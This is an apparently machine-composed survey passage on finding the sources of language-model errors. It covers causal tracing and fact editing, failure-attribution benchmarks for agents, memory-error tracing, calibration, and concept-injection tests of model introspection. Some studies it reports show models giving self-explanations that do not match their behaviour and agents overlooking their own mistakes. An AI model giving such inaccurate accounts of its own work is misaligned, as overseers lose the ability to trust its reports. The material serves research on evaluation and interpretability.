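4. Do the same for every token and layer.

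The recovery is the tracing effect:

tracing effect = p(Seattle | noisy name, one state restored) − p(Seattle | noisy name)

Researchers usually restore several neighboring layers at once. A large effect means that the restored states carry information that leads to "Seattle". The average effect over many facts was largest in early layers. ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing one matrix in one layer, therefore edits an early layer, the sixth, in a model called GPT-J.

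Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit that fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then tried to replace each with a falsehood at nine different layers. They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability p the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so facts that seemed to be stored there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit at that layer. Over all nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

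ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little for tracing to predict and may have made the test unfair. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. It helped most clearly in an artificial task that closely resembled tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy name.

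Hase and colleagues suggest this happens because information builds up over many layers, and a change in one can override what the others contribute. An edit at layer 6 might therefore correct the bridge's date even if tracing pointed to layer 18. The successful edit wouldn't prove that the error had been at layer 6. Training could likewise remove the two-weight network's error by changing the sound weight. The researchers argue that where a model carries a fact is a different question from where a developer can best change it, and they don't conclude that tracing is wrong.

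Some later work finds a closer match between tracing and editing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better edits at the layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation between tracing effects and edit success across layers was 0.98 in one of these models but only 0.33 in another. These comparisons concern which layers work best in general. They don't show that tracing a single fact, such as the bridge's date, would reveal the best layer for editing it, so they are compatible with the result for GPT-J.

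Other work casts doubt on the idea that a model stores each fact in a single place. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for small sets of model components that supported one fact in one question format, such as an open question or multiple choice. In a test on countries' official languages, disabling such a set cut accuracy on the fact by 29–89% in the chosen format, but by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format.

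The search deliberately favored components that affected only one format, so it would tend to miss any that several formats share. However, the separation also held for wordings that the search hadn't used, and another experiment found signs of it during training. In 47.9% of the cases tested, a model that could already produce a fact in one format failed to produce it in another by the expected point, although it could handle that format for other facts. If a developer corrects the bridge's date and checks only open questions, the model may therefore still answer 1932 to multiple-choice questions.

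Separate storage may also help explain why reasoning improves recall. On questions about landmarks, disabling the components for the question's format cut accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Disabling the components for a different format hurt reasoning more than direct answers, which suggests that reasoning draws on several stored versions of a fact.

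### What behavior and internals can each show

A right answer that the model couldn't easily have guessed is good evidence that it has stored the fact, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because another wording might have worked. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, therefore treat a fact as accessible if any equivalent rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer. They point out that the share of facts that fail this test is only an upper bound on the share the model can't reach. The model's answers alone also can't show whether a fact that never comes out is stored but unreachable or was never stored.

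More attempts also produce more lucky guesses. A model that guesses right one time in ten has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 independent tries. Counting any success as knowledge will therefore include some guesses, while requiring six successes out of six, as Simhi and colleagues do, will miss facts the model knows but recalls unreliably.

A model's internal states can reveal facts that its answers don't. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models with a public training corpus, so they could check what the models had seen. For rare facts, a simple classifier that read the internal states scored 84%, while the models' own answers scored 54%. Across all the factual questions, the classifier scored 71–83% on material from the corpus but only 51–64% on events after the training cutoff. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because of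 the questions about later events, Ye and colleagues kept only those that all the models had repeatedly failed. A similar comparison with unseen facts would also help to interpret WikiProfile.

A classifier can also pick up information that the model never uses. The state swap by Jang and colleagues is stronger evidence, because it made the model produce the answer. But even a successful swap can't show whether the stored answer is true, since the swap would also work for a misprint the model learned thoroughly.

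## Errors of processing: finding the step that went wrong

A model can have learned the right facts, be able to recall them, and still go wrong on the way to an answer. In one respect these errors are the easiest to investigate. A model or agent usually writes down its steps, so an investigator only has to search a record of a few lines to hundreds of thousands of tokens, rather than billions of parameters or millions of web pages. Yet models have been surprisingly bad at identifying the wrong step, even when they can read the whole record. They are improving, though the labels researchers use to grade them also have problems.

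### Repairing a mistake without finding it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested finding errors separately from repairing them in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023). They had Google's PaLM 2 solve five kinds of puzzle step by step, including sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects that people swap. For each of 2,186 solutions, they recorded where the first mistake was, if there was one. In one solution, the model was sorting four words and dropped "hypochlorite" in its fourth step. Spotting such a mistake takes patience but no expertise, and human annotators agreed almost perfectly on the four kinds of puzzle they labeled.

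Five models then had to name the first faulty step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct overall, and PaLM 2 scored below 25%. Scores depended heavily on how the question was asked. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step before judging it, its score was 90.7% on the swapped objects but 10.3% on a set of logic puzzles.

Checking every step separately also led to more false alarms on sound solutions. This matters more as solutions get longer. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, it has only a 38% chance of reaching a mistake at step 20 without a false alarm.

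For the repair test, a program kept everything before the labeled mistake and had PaLM 2 rewrite that step, with some randomness, until the step changed or eight tries had failed. The model then finished the solution. This corrected 18–44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, while restarting from a random step corrected 5–22%. Restarting at the labeled mistake also changed as many as 11% of the originally correct answers to wrong ones.

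This is repair only in a limited sense, because the model got a second try from the right place without learning what the mistake was, or even that it had made one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the location of a mistake is useful, but weaker evidence that the model could understand a mistake once somebody pointed it out. Samanta and colleagues later built the same kind of restart into training.

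The location also doesn't have to be right every time. When Tyen and colleagues mixed true locations with random ones, the gains exceeded the losses on most puzzles once about 60–70% of the locations were true. GPT-4 found the right location less often than that. A smaller version of PaLM 2, trained to find mistakes in four kinds of puzzle and tested on the fifth, beat a larger version that was only prompted on four of the five kinds, but its best score was 37.7%.

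*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's work even when given a correct reference solution. One likely reason is that a student may solve the problem in a different but valid way, so a step that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong.

### Which agent, and which step

Agents make the search harder because their records include web pages, tool results and messages between agents. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When to measure how well models can do this search. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems working on research questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure of 15–30% of their labels in the first round and settled those by discussion.

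The researchers tried three ways of having a model judge a run. The model could read the whole record at once, go through it step by step and stop at the first mistake it found, or do a binary search, repeatedly choosing the half that it thought contained the mistake. At best, the judge named the labeled agent in 53.5% of runs and the labeled step in 14.2%, and some methods did worse than chance. On the longer runs, which came from one carefully hand-built system, the judge named the labeled step in at most 8.8% of cases.

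Part of the gap between the two figures arises because the hand-built system had five agents but often dozens of steps, so a judge that picks the wrong step can still name the right agent. Binary search also fails if the judge makes a single wrong choice. Searching a record of 64 steps takes six choices, so a judge that gets each one right 80% of the time will reach the right step in only 26% of runs.

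Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested recent models on parts of the same benchmark in October 2026. Claude Opus 5 named the labeled step in 50.8% of the short runs, which average 9 steps, and in 35.7% of the long ones, which average 29. GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly better on the short runs, at 52.4%, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better on the long ones, at 39.3%.

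These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs, so Opus 5 was right on 32 of the short runs and 10 of the long ones. The 95% intervals are roughly 39% to 63% for the short runs and 21% to 54% for the long ones. Differences of a run or two between models are therefore not meaningful, but the improvement since 2025 on the long runs is too large to be explained by chance. Some of that improvement could have come from training on the benchmark, which has been public for over a year.

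### What a model's internal states add

Zheng and colleagues also searched models' internal states for information about the faulty step beyond what appeared in the models' output. They ran seven small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on each record and saved the internal state at the last token of every step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, to separate the steps labeled as faulty from all the others. In a new run, they took the step with the highest probe score as the faulty one.

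In a second method, called grafting, they looked for attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, that concentrated on the faulty step. These heads voted on the step, and the researchers added a signal for the winner to the components that produce the model's answer. The table gives the range of step accuracy across the seven models:

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
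|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompting methods | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |

A 7-billion-parameter model with a probe came within two runs of Claude Opus 5 on the short set. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the information but fail to express it.

That may be too strong. The probe learned from labeled failures, while the prompted models had no such training, so the probe may have learned what a faulty step in this benchmark tends to look like rather than reading off a judgment the model had already made. Grafting has a similar problem, because the researchers used the labels to choose the heads. They also tried a probe at two places in every layer and don't explain how they chose the one they report. If they chose it by its test result, the best of dozens of probes on 28 runs would look good partly by chance. Still, the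 probe beat prompting for all seven models on both sets, which selection alone seems unlikely to produce.

### Close to the right step

The runs in Who&When are attempts to answer questions. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied agents that fix software, operate a computer through a terminal and analyze biological data. Their benchmark, Traverse, contains 1,423 runs. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run, counting a decision as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. Results for four of the six judges were:

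| Judge | Software: exact step | Software: within three steps | Terminal: exact step | Biology: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

GPT-5.5 picked a step within three steps of the error more than twice as often as it picked the exact step. This helps developers, because reading seven steps is quicker than reading a whole run. It is weaker evidence that the model can diagnose errors, because seven steps is a quarter of the average software run of 28 steps.

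Rahman and colleagues report that noticing a failure is much easier than locating it. They measure detection by F1, which combines the share of failures a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best scores were 69.9 on software tasks and 88.2 on terminal tasks. But a judge that called every run a failure would score about 67.5 and 85.7 on the same runs, so these scores are weak evidence of reliable detection. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software runs but raised many false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but caught 32%.

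Judges name the wrong step partly because of how errors spread. In software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, so an early mistake tends to be followed by more visible ones. Invalid commands and other faulty actions made up 45% of all mistakes, but only about a third of them started a new problem, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. AI judges classified the mistakes and agreed only moderately with each other, so the exact shares are uncertain. In 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the final step looked correct on its own, so the end of the record often contains no clue to what went wrong.

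A judge that matches the label may still not have found the cause. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from many points in 107 failed software runs and estimated the chance of success from each point, much as Math-Shepherd does for written solutions. A step that leaves this chance unchanged did not cause the failure, even if it looks like a mistake.

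Four AI judges had labeled first mistakes in these runs using Traverse's rules. At 66% of the labeled steps, the agent's estimated chance of success did not fall, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Judges from different model families named the same step in only 21 of 57 cases, and the newest judges reported mistakes in nearly all of the successful runs they saw. The human labels in Traverse may well be better than these. An estimate can also stay flat because the agent had almost no chance of success from the start. But the result suggests that the first step a careful reader would object to is often not the step that lost the run.

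### Planting the error

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by planting the error themselves. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, started from successful runs, replayed each one exactly up to some step, made the agent commit an error there and let the run continue. They kept a run only if the planted error turned success into failure, as the later study *ReCast* (2026) explains. This produced 12,326 failed runs covering 18 types of error, far more than experts could label at nearly half an hour per run.

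When researchers plant an error in a successful run, they also have the same run without the mistake, which they don't have for an error that a person has labeled. They know where the planted error entered, so annotators can't disagree about whether to name the faulty plan or the action that followed it. Some ambiguity remains, because a later step might have caught the error. *DeFA* (2026), which tests a tracing method on 300 runs with planted errors, notes that some have more than one acceptable answer.

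Planted errors have a different weakness in that their wording can reveal them. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, showed this with a very crude classifier that scores each step only by the words in it, without access to the task or any other step. It therefore can't detect, for example, that an agent claims to have a book it failed to find earlier. Yet in one of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, it picked the planted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, which read everything, did so in 58.8%. In a second system, it was right in 95.2% of 3,276 runs, using only the agent's reasoning. The words with the largest weights in the first system were ordinary ones such as "already", "so" and "now". Agents apparently write a little differently when they are told to make a mistake than when they make one on their own.

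The first system had a second clue to the planted error's location. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error, because the resumed part of the run contained none. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and both reached nearly 100%, but they had largely learned to find where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the empty steps after the error, the smaller model lost 98 to 99 points and the larger one 31 to 36, while models without this training lost at most 9.

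Results on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, show how much planted errors can distort a comparison. The word classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. On the published mixture, both scored 50.3%. A probe on the internal states of an 8-billion-parameter model did 11 to 12 percentage points better than the word classifier on both kinds of failure, so internal states seem to carry some information that the words don't. But there were only 55 natural failures, and the probe found 30.9% of them, still far below GPT-4.1. This is a reason for caution about probes generally, though Zheng and colleagues tested theirs on natural failures.

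The same caution applies to models trained specifically to find faults. *AgenTracer* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter model trained on replayed runs and planted errors, which beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18%. Since Who&When contains natural failures, the model can't have relied only on the traces that planting leaves. Rahman and colleagues trained an even smaller model, Scout, on human labels. It located failures better than the large judges, including in biology, which its training had not covered. When Scout chose among several attempts at each terminal task, 90.2% of the chosen attempts succeeded, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. A small model can evidently learn to find the faulty step if it is trained on good examples.

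### Tracing a memory error backward

In all the work so far, the judge reads somebody else's record or treats its own as if it were. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, had a model trace failures in a memory that it had built itself. Their assistant talks with a user over many sessions, about pictures as well as text, and keeps notes. Four operations stand between a conversation and a later answer:

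- Write: the model turns each turn of the conversation into a record.
- Update: it merges the record with an older one on the same subject, or stores it separately.
- Retrieve: when a question comes in, the system selects a few records.
- Answer: the model answers from those records.

Suppose a user shows the assistant a photograph of the bridge's plaque, which gives the year 1923. Months later the user asks when the bridge opened, and the assistant answers 1932. It may have misread the plaque when it wrote the record, lost the year when merging records, retrieved a record about a different bridge, or misread a correct record. Jiang and colleagues define the source as the earliest operation that received the needed fact and failed to pass it on. This definition is easier to apply than most because every operation has a known input and output.

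On a test of 1,711 questions, an assistant with 4 billion parameters got 467 wrong. The researchers traced 394 of these errors to their source with counterfactual tests, which replaced each operation's output with a correct one. Retrieval caused 34% of the 394, writing 18% and updating 10%, so 62% began before the model started to answer. The researchers did the tracing themselves and had the correct answers, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have found the errors.

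The first version of the model's own diagnosis worked poorly. A larger assistant, with 30 billion parameters, was told that an answer was wrong, read the whole history of the relevant records at once and named the faulty operation. In 74% of 215 failures, it first named the answering step. On questions that weren't yes-or-no, the repairs that followed recovered 32% of the failures, compared with 31% for answering again more carefully, so the diagnosis added almost nothing.

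A false record looks exactly like evidence, so telling a model that its answer is wrong does not show that the record is at fault. When Jiang and colleagues planted false values in records, 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited a false record.

MemDoctor replaces the single overall judgment with a series of narrow checks. The model lists the facts that the question requires, here the year on the plaque, and looks for them from the answer backward:

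1. If the retrieved records state the year, and it differs from the year in the answer, the answering step is at fault.
2. If they don't state it, but a record that ranked too low for retrieval does, retrieval is at fault.
3. If no current record has it, but an earlier version of one did, an update lost it.
4. If no version ever had it correctly, the fault lies in writing, and the model rewrites the record from the original conversation.

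At each point, the software accepts the model's claim, however plausible, only if it can find the cited fact in a record, an earlier version or a stored picture. The model works backward, moving to an earlier operation only after ruling out the later one. An early version of these stepwise checks recovered 60% of the failures, nearly twice as many as the single judgment, though it made more calls to the model.

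In one example, a conversation gave a saving in delivery time of 20–40%, and the researchers changed the record to read "by a significant amount". When asked how large the saving was, the model answered "a significant amount". It reviewed that answer and found nothing wrong, because the record supported it. The separate check tested whether the record contained a figure. It didn't, so the check sent the model back to the original conversation, where the figure was.

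Jiang and colleagues then tested how well the model could locate the source of 247 failures whose sources had been planted. In the first round, the model got no feedback and judged a third of the failures to be correct. For up to four more rounds, it was told only that its answers were wrong. About 60% of its diagnoses in the second to fourth rounds named the answering step. The writing step became the most common diagnosis only in the fifth round.

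By the end, the model had named the true source in 67% of the failures and given the right answer in 62%. The first figure is easy to reach, because naming the right operation in any round counts as a success and there are only four to choose from. Picking one at random in each round, over the same number of rounds, would succeed about 55% of the time. Finding the source and fixing the answer did not always go together. When facts were missing from a record, the model located 68% of the faults but recovered only 30% of the answers. When values were false, it located 57% of the faults but recovered 67% of the answers, so it reached some right answers after a wrong diagnosis.

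The smaller assistant, given no feedback on the ordinary questions, corrected 94 of its 467 failures and changed 44 of its 1,244 right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.6%.

### When the evidence is in the record

MemDoctor works when something in memory contradicts the error or is visibly missing. When false values were planted and the model got no feedback, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases. If every record and every earlier version gives the wrong year, 1932, checking against memory only confirms it. The original conversation would reveal the error, but the model goes back to it only after it suspects the record. A planted false value led to a wrong answer 71% of the time when no other record or picture contained the fact, and 12% of the time when one did.

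Evidence from outside the system can also expose an error. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of the affected runs but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message revealed the problem. Agents at a terminal usually noticed that something had gone wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. The researchers attribute this to poorer feedback, though differences between the tasks may also explain part of the gap. Across all runs, agents caught a mistake without a prompt from the environment in only about one case in seven.

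Faults that raise no alarm are harder to trace. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) planted such faults in databases and had agents investigate. In one case, a company's dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table three processing steps earlier supplied the previous day's exchange rates. Seven commercial models found the right source in 48% of such cases on average. In about 18% of their correct diagnoses, the agent had inspected fewer than half of the objects on the path from the fault to the symptom. Some of those diagnoses were presumably lucky guesses, but any benchmark that checks only the named source would count them as successes.

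Judges find errors less reliably in longer records, even when the records contain the necessary evidence. The judges in the table above did best in biology, where runs average 10 steps, though that result rests on only 38 failed runs. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, argue that on long records a judge stops at the first plausible fault and leaves most of the record unread. They tested this on 50 failures with a median record length of 286,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8's F1 rose from 0.471 to 0.608 when it was asked three more times to challenge its diagnosis with evidence it hadn't yet examined, but only to 0.479 when it was simply asked to reconsider.

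The same pressure hurt performance on short records. GPT-5.5's score on part of Who&When fell from 0.516 to 0.437, probably because it had already read everything and could only replace good answers with worse ones. More capable models didn't remove the problem either. On another set of long records, Claude Fable 5 scored slightly lower than the older Opus 4.8 with the same method. The extra search didn't improve results on the largest third of the 50 records.

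In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up through several weak decisions, with no single turning point. They left these runs out of the analysis of first mistakes, so the accuracy figures cover only runs that had a single turning point. A developer with a new failure doesn't know in advance which kind it is, and a judge that must name one step will do so even when no single step caused the failure.

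## Self-diagnosis: whether a model has special access to its own workings

Most of the judges in the agent studies had only a transcript. A model that explains its own mistake has the same transcript, but its internal states may also hold traces of the computation that produced its answer, which a reader of the text can't see. If the model could report those traces, it might be able to explain why it answered 1932, when an outside judge could only guess.

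Philosophers call special access to one's own workings "privileged access". *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. You know you are hungry without observing yourself, but other people have to infer it from your face or words. A language model has privileged access if it knows something about its own processing that an observer with the same transcripts could not infer.

An accurate self-report is therefore not enough to show that a model has special access to its own workings. After writing a sentence, a model can identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But a different model that reads the same sentence does just as well, so the temperature can evidently be inferred from the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, counts this among the negative results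 for special access.

### Knowing how often without knowing why

Calibration is a more modest kind of self-knowledge. In the usual sense, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. An assistant that dates 100 obscure bridges with 70% confidence each time, and gets 70 right, is perfectly calibrated on those questions. Some of the 30 errors may come from misprints in the training data, some from confusing two bridges and some from guessing. Because the assistant was equally confident in every answer, its confidence can't be used to distinguish these causes. It could have arrived at the 70% figure by learning that it gets about three in ten such questions wrong.

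Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to answer when it should. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models on invented entities, events after their training and other things they were unlikely to know. The models that declined more often were not reliably better calibrated when they did answer, although 14 models are too few to rule out a connection.

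A plausible explanation is even weaker evidence of special access. If a user asks the assistant why it answered 1932, it may reply that it confused the bridge with the one upstream. That may be true, but anyone who knew about both bridges could have suggested it.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for private information that a model might have about whether its answer would be right. They trained one classifier on the model's internal states at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and another to make the same prediction from a different model's states. If the model has such private information, the first classifier should be more accurate.

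Ashuach and colleagues found that, on full sets of questions, a model's own internal states were mostly no better than another model's for predicting whether it was right. But the three main models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were right or wrong together on 75–80% of the questions, so one model's states could also predict another's correctness. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own states had a small advantage for factual questions, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside classifier and a perfect score, but no advantage in mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found that models were not consistently better at predicting their own correctness than at predicting other models'.

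The factual result is modest evidence that a model's states hold private information about whether it will succeed. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) also reports an internal signal, separate from word probabilities, that predicts which errors a model can correct. Neither result shows that a model can identify the cause of an error. As with the information that probes use to find faulty steps, the model may never use this private information or signal in its own reports.

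### Planting a concept

To test self-reports directly, researchers need to know what is in the model's internal states, which they call activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by putting something there. The method, concept injection, works as follows for the concept "bread":

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it replies.
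2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The remaining pattern, v, stands for bread.
3. Start a new conversation, explain that a researcher may inject a "thought" into the model's activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While the model processes the question and replies, add the pattern to its activations h at that layer: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength.
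5. Repeat the question without an injection, to count false alarms.

The text of the conversation is the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the reply must come from the activations. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, the model might write "bread", notice that the word was out of place, and infer the injection from its own text.

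Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. That many trials can't rule out a true false-alarm rate of 3%, but even that rate would be far too low to explain the successes. The injections also didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

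The model failed much more often than it succeeded. It often missed weak injections, and strong ones made it talk about the concept without recognizing that anything was wrong. In one failure, with the concept "ocean", Claude denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey's definition of introspection has four conditions. A model's report of its own state must be accurate, depend on that state, and not come from reading the model's own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, instead of merely putting the state into words. Lindsey concedes that the experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition, and much of the later debate is about it.

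### Noticing without naming

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its usable replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%.

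Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly identify the concept, their wrong guesses should be close to it in meaning, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has changed without detecting what it is.

They attribute the correct names to a side effect of the method. Adding the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread", so it can name the concept without examining its activations. Two further tests support this explanation. When the injection stopped before the reply began, correct naming fell sharply. When they placed the concept word in the model's earlier turn, naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.

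This could explain how Claude named the injected concepts in Lindsey's successful trials, if Claude works the same way. It doesn't explain how Claude detected the injections, but Lederman and Mahowald found reasons for caution there too. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say "yes" when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a setting where it reported injections in itself clearly more often, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models an injection can shift answers toward "yes" even for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so a bare "yes" from a small model is poor evidence that it detected an injection.

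Results for models that process images as well as text partly support the distinction between noticing and naming. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials. It reported only 9% of injected random patterns, which suggests that detection depends partly on what researchers inject. When asked about its thoughts, Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often than could be explained by the injection making the word more likely. The claim that models notice a change but not its content may therefore not hold for some models.

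### What does the detecting

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how the same Gemma model detects an injected concept. Some internal features, which the paper calls gates, normally make the model answer that it detects nothing. An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress these gates. Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on much the same gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other, later parts of the model, which explains why a model can often detect an injection without being able to name the concept.

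The mechanism also explains the lack of false alarms. The developers of OLMo 3.1 released copies of the model from each stage of training. The early copies often reported injected thoughts when there were none, and could not distinguish these trials from trials with a real injection. The ability to distinguish them appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, which also brought false alarms close to zero.

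Post-training also suppresses some correct reports. When the researchers removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. A success rate like Lindsey's 20% may therefore understate what a model can detect.

These experiments make it unlikely that the model reports injections only because it generally tends to say "yes", but they don't show that it represents its activations as its own. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would detect injections reliably, but it would not be introspective.

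Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish an injection from other oddities. In some trials they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought. That result is only weak evidence against special access, because neither choice described what had happened. But when the researchers added manipulation of the text as a third choice, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened.

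A general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain these results and Lindsey's detections equally well. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, because outsiders can't alter the models' activations. They accept that concept injection tests for privileged access, since the only change is inside the model. They conclude only that success on this test doesn't prove models can introspect, not that models can't.

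Their paper casts more doubt on another kind of evidence. Some earlier studies sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations and found that the model could learn to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues predicted the groups just as well from the input words alone, so the models in those studies may not have needed access to their activations.

### Explaining a real mistake

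Ordinary mistakes happen without anyone first planting a foreign pattern. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) examined how six models explain a mistake that several of them make often. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written short answers about happiness, and the youngest wrote the most formal one. The models matched each answer to its writer and stated their confidence. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked for an explanation.

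| Model | Correct matches | Mean confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

The first two columns of figures are for sessions without extra information about the texts, where guessing would give 33% accuracy. DeepSeek V4 named stereotyping far more often than the other models, but had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. It attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 90% of trials. Lee concludes that the model that names the bias most fluently is also the one most governed by it.

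The order of the lowest-ranked models is uncertain, because DeepSeek V4 made 29 correct matches out of 126 and GPT-4o made 32. The three weakest models did about equally badly, but they mentioned stereotypes in 60%, 4% and 2% of their explanations. Evidently, we can't infer much about how biased a model's judgments are from how readily it criticizes itself.

DeepSeek V4's explanations may still be correct, since formal writing probably did make the author seem older. But Lee had already revealed the ages, and any reader who saw them beside the texts could give the same explanation. Another condition comes closer to a test. Lee added a sentence beforehand to point out that writers may adapt their style to their audience, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek V4's accuracy didn't improve, so it could name the bias afterwards but did not benefit from a warning about it.

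The study also shows that good average calibration can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence almost equaled its accuracy, but across the matching conditions it was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. All these figures come from three short texts. Lee also counted words beginning with "stereotyp" without checking how each explanation used them. Because every session was separate, the study can't show whether a model would have done better after explaining its mistake.

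Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations of real mistakes by experiment. In one case, Gemma 3 gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. An investigating model produced the hypothesis that the parameter names, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies with the original names, and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

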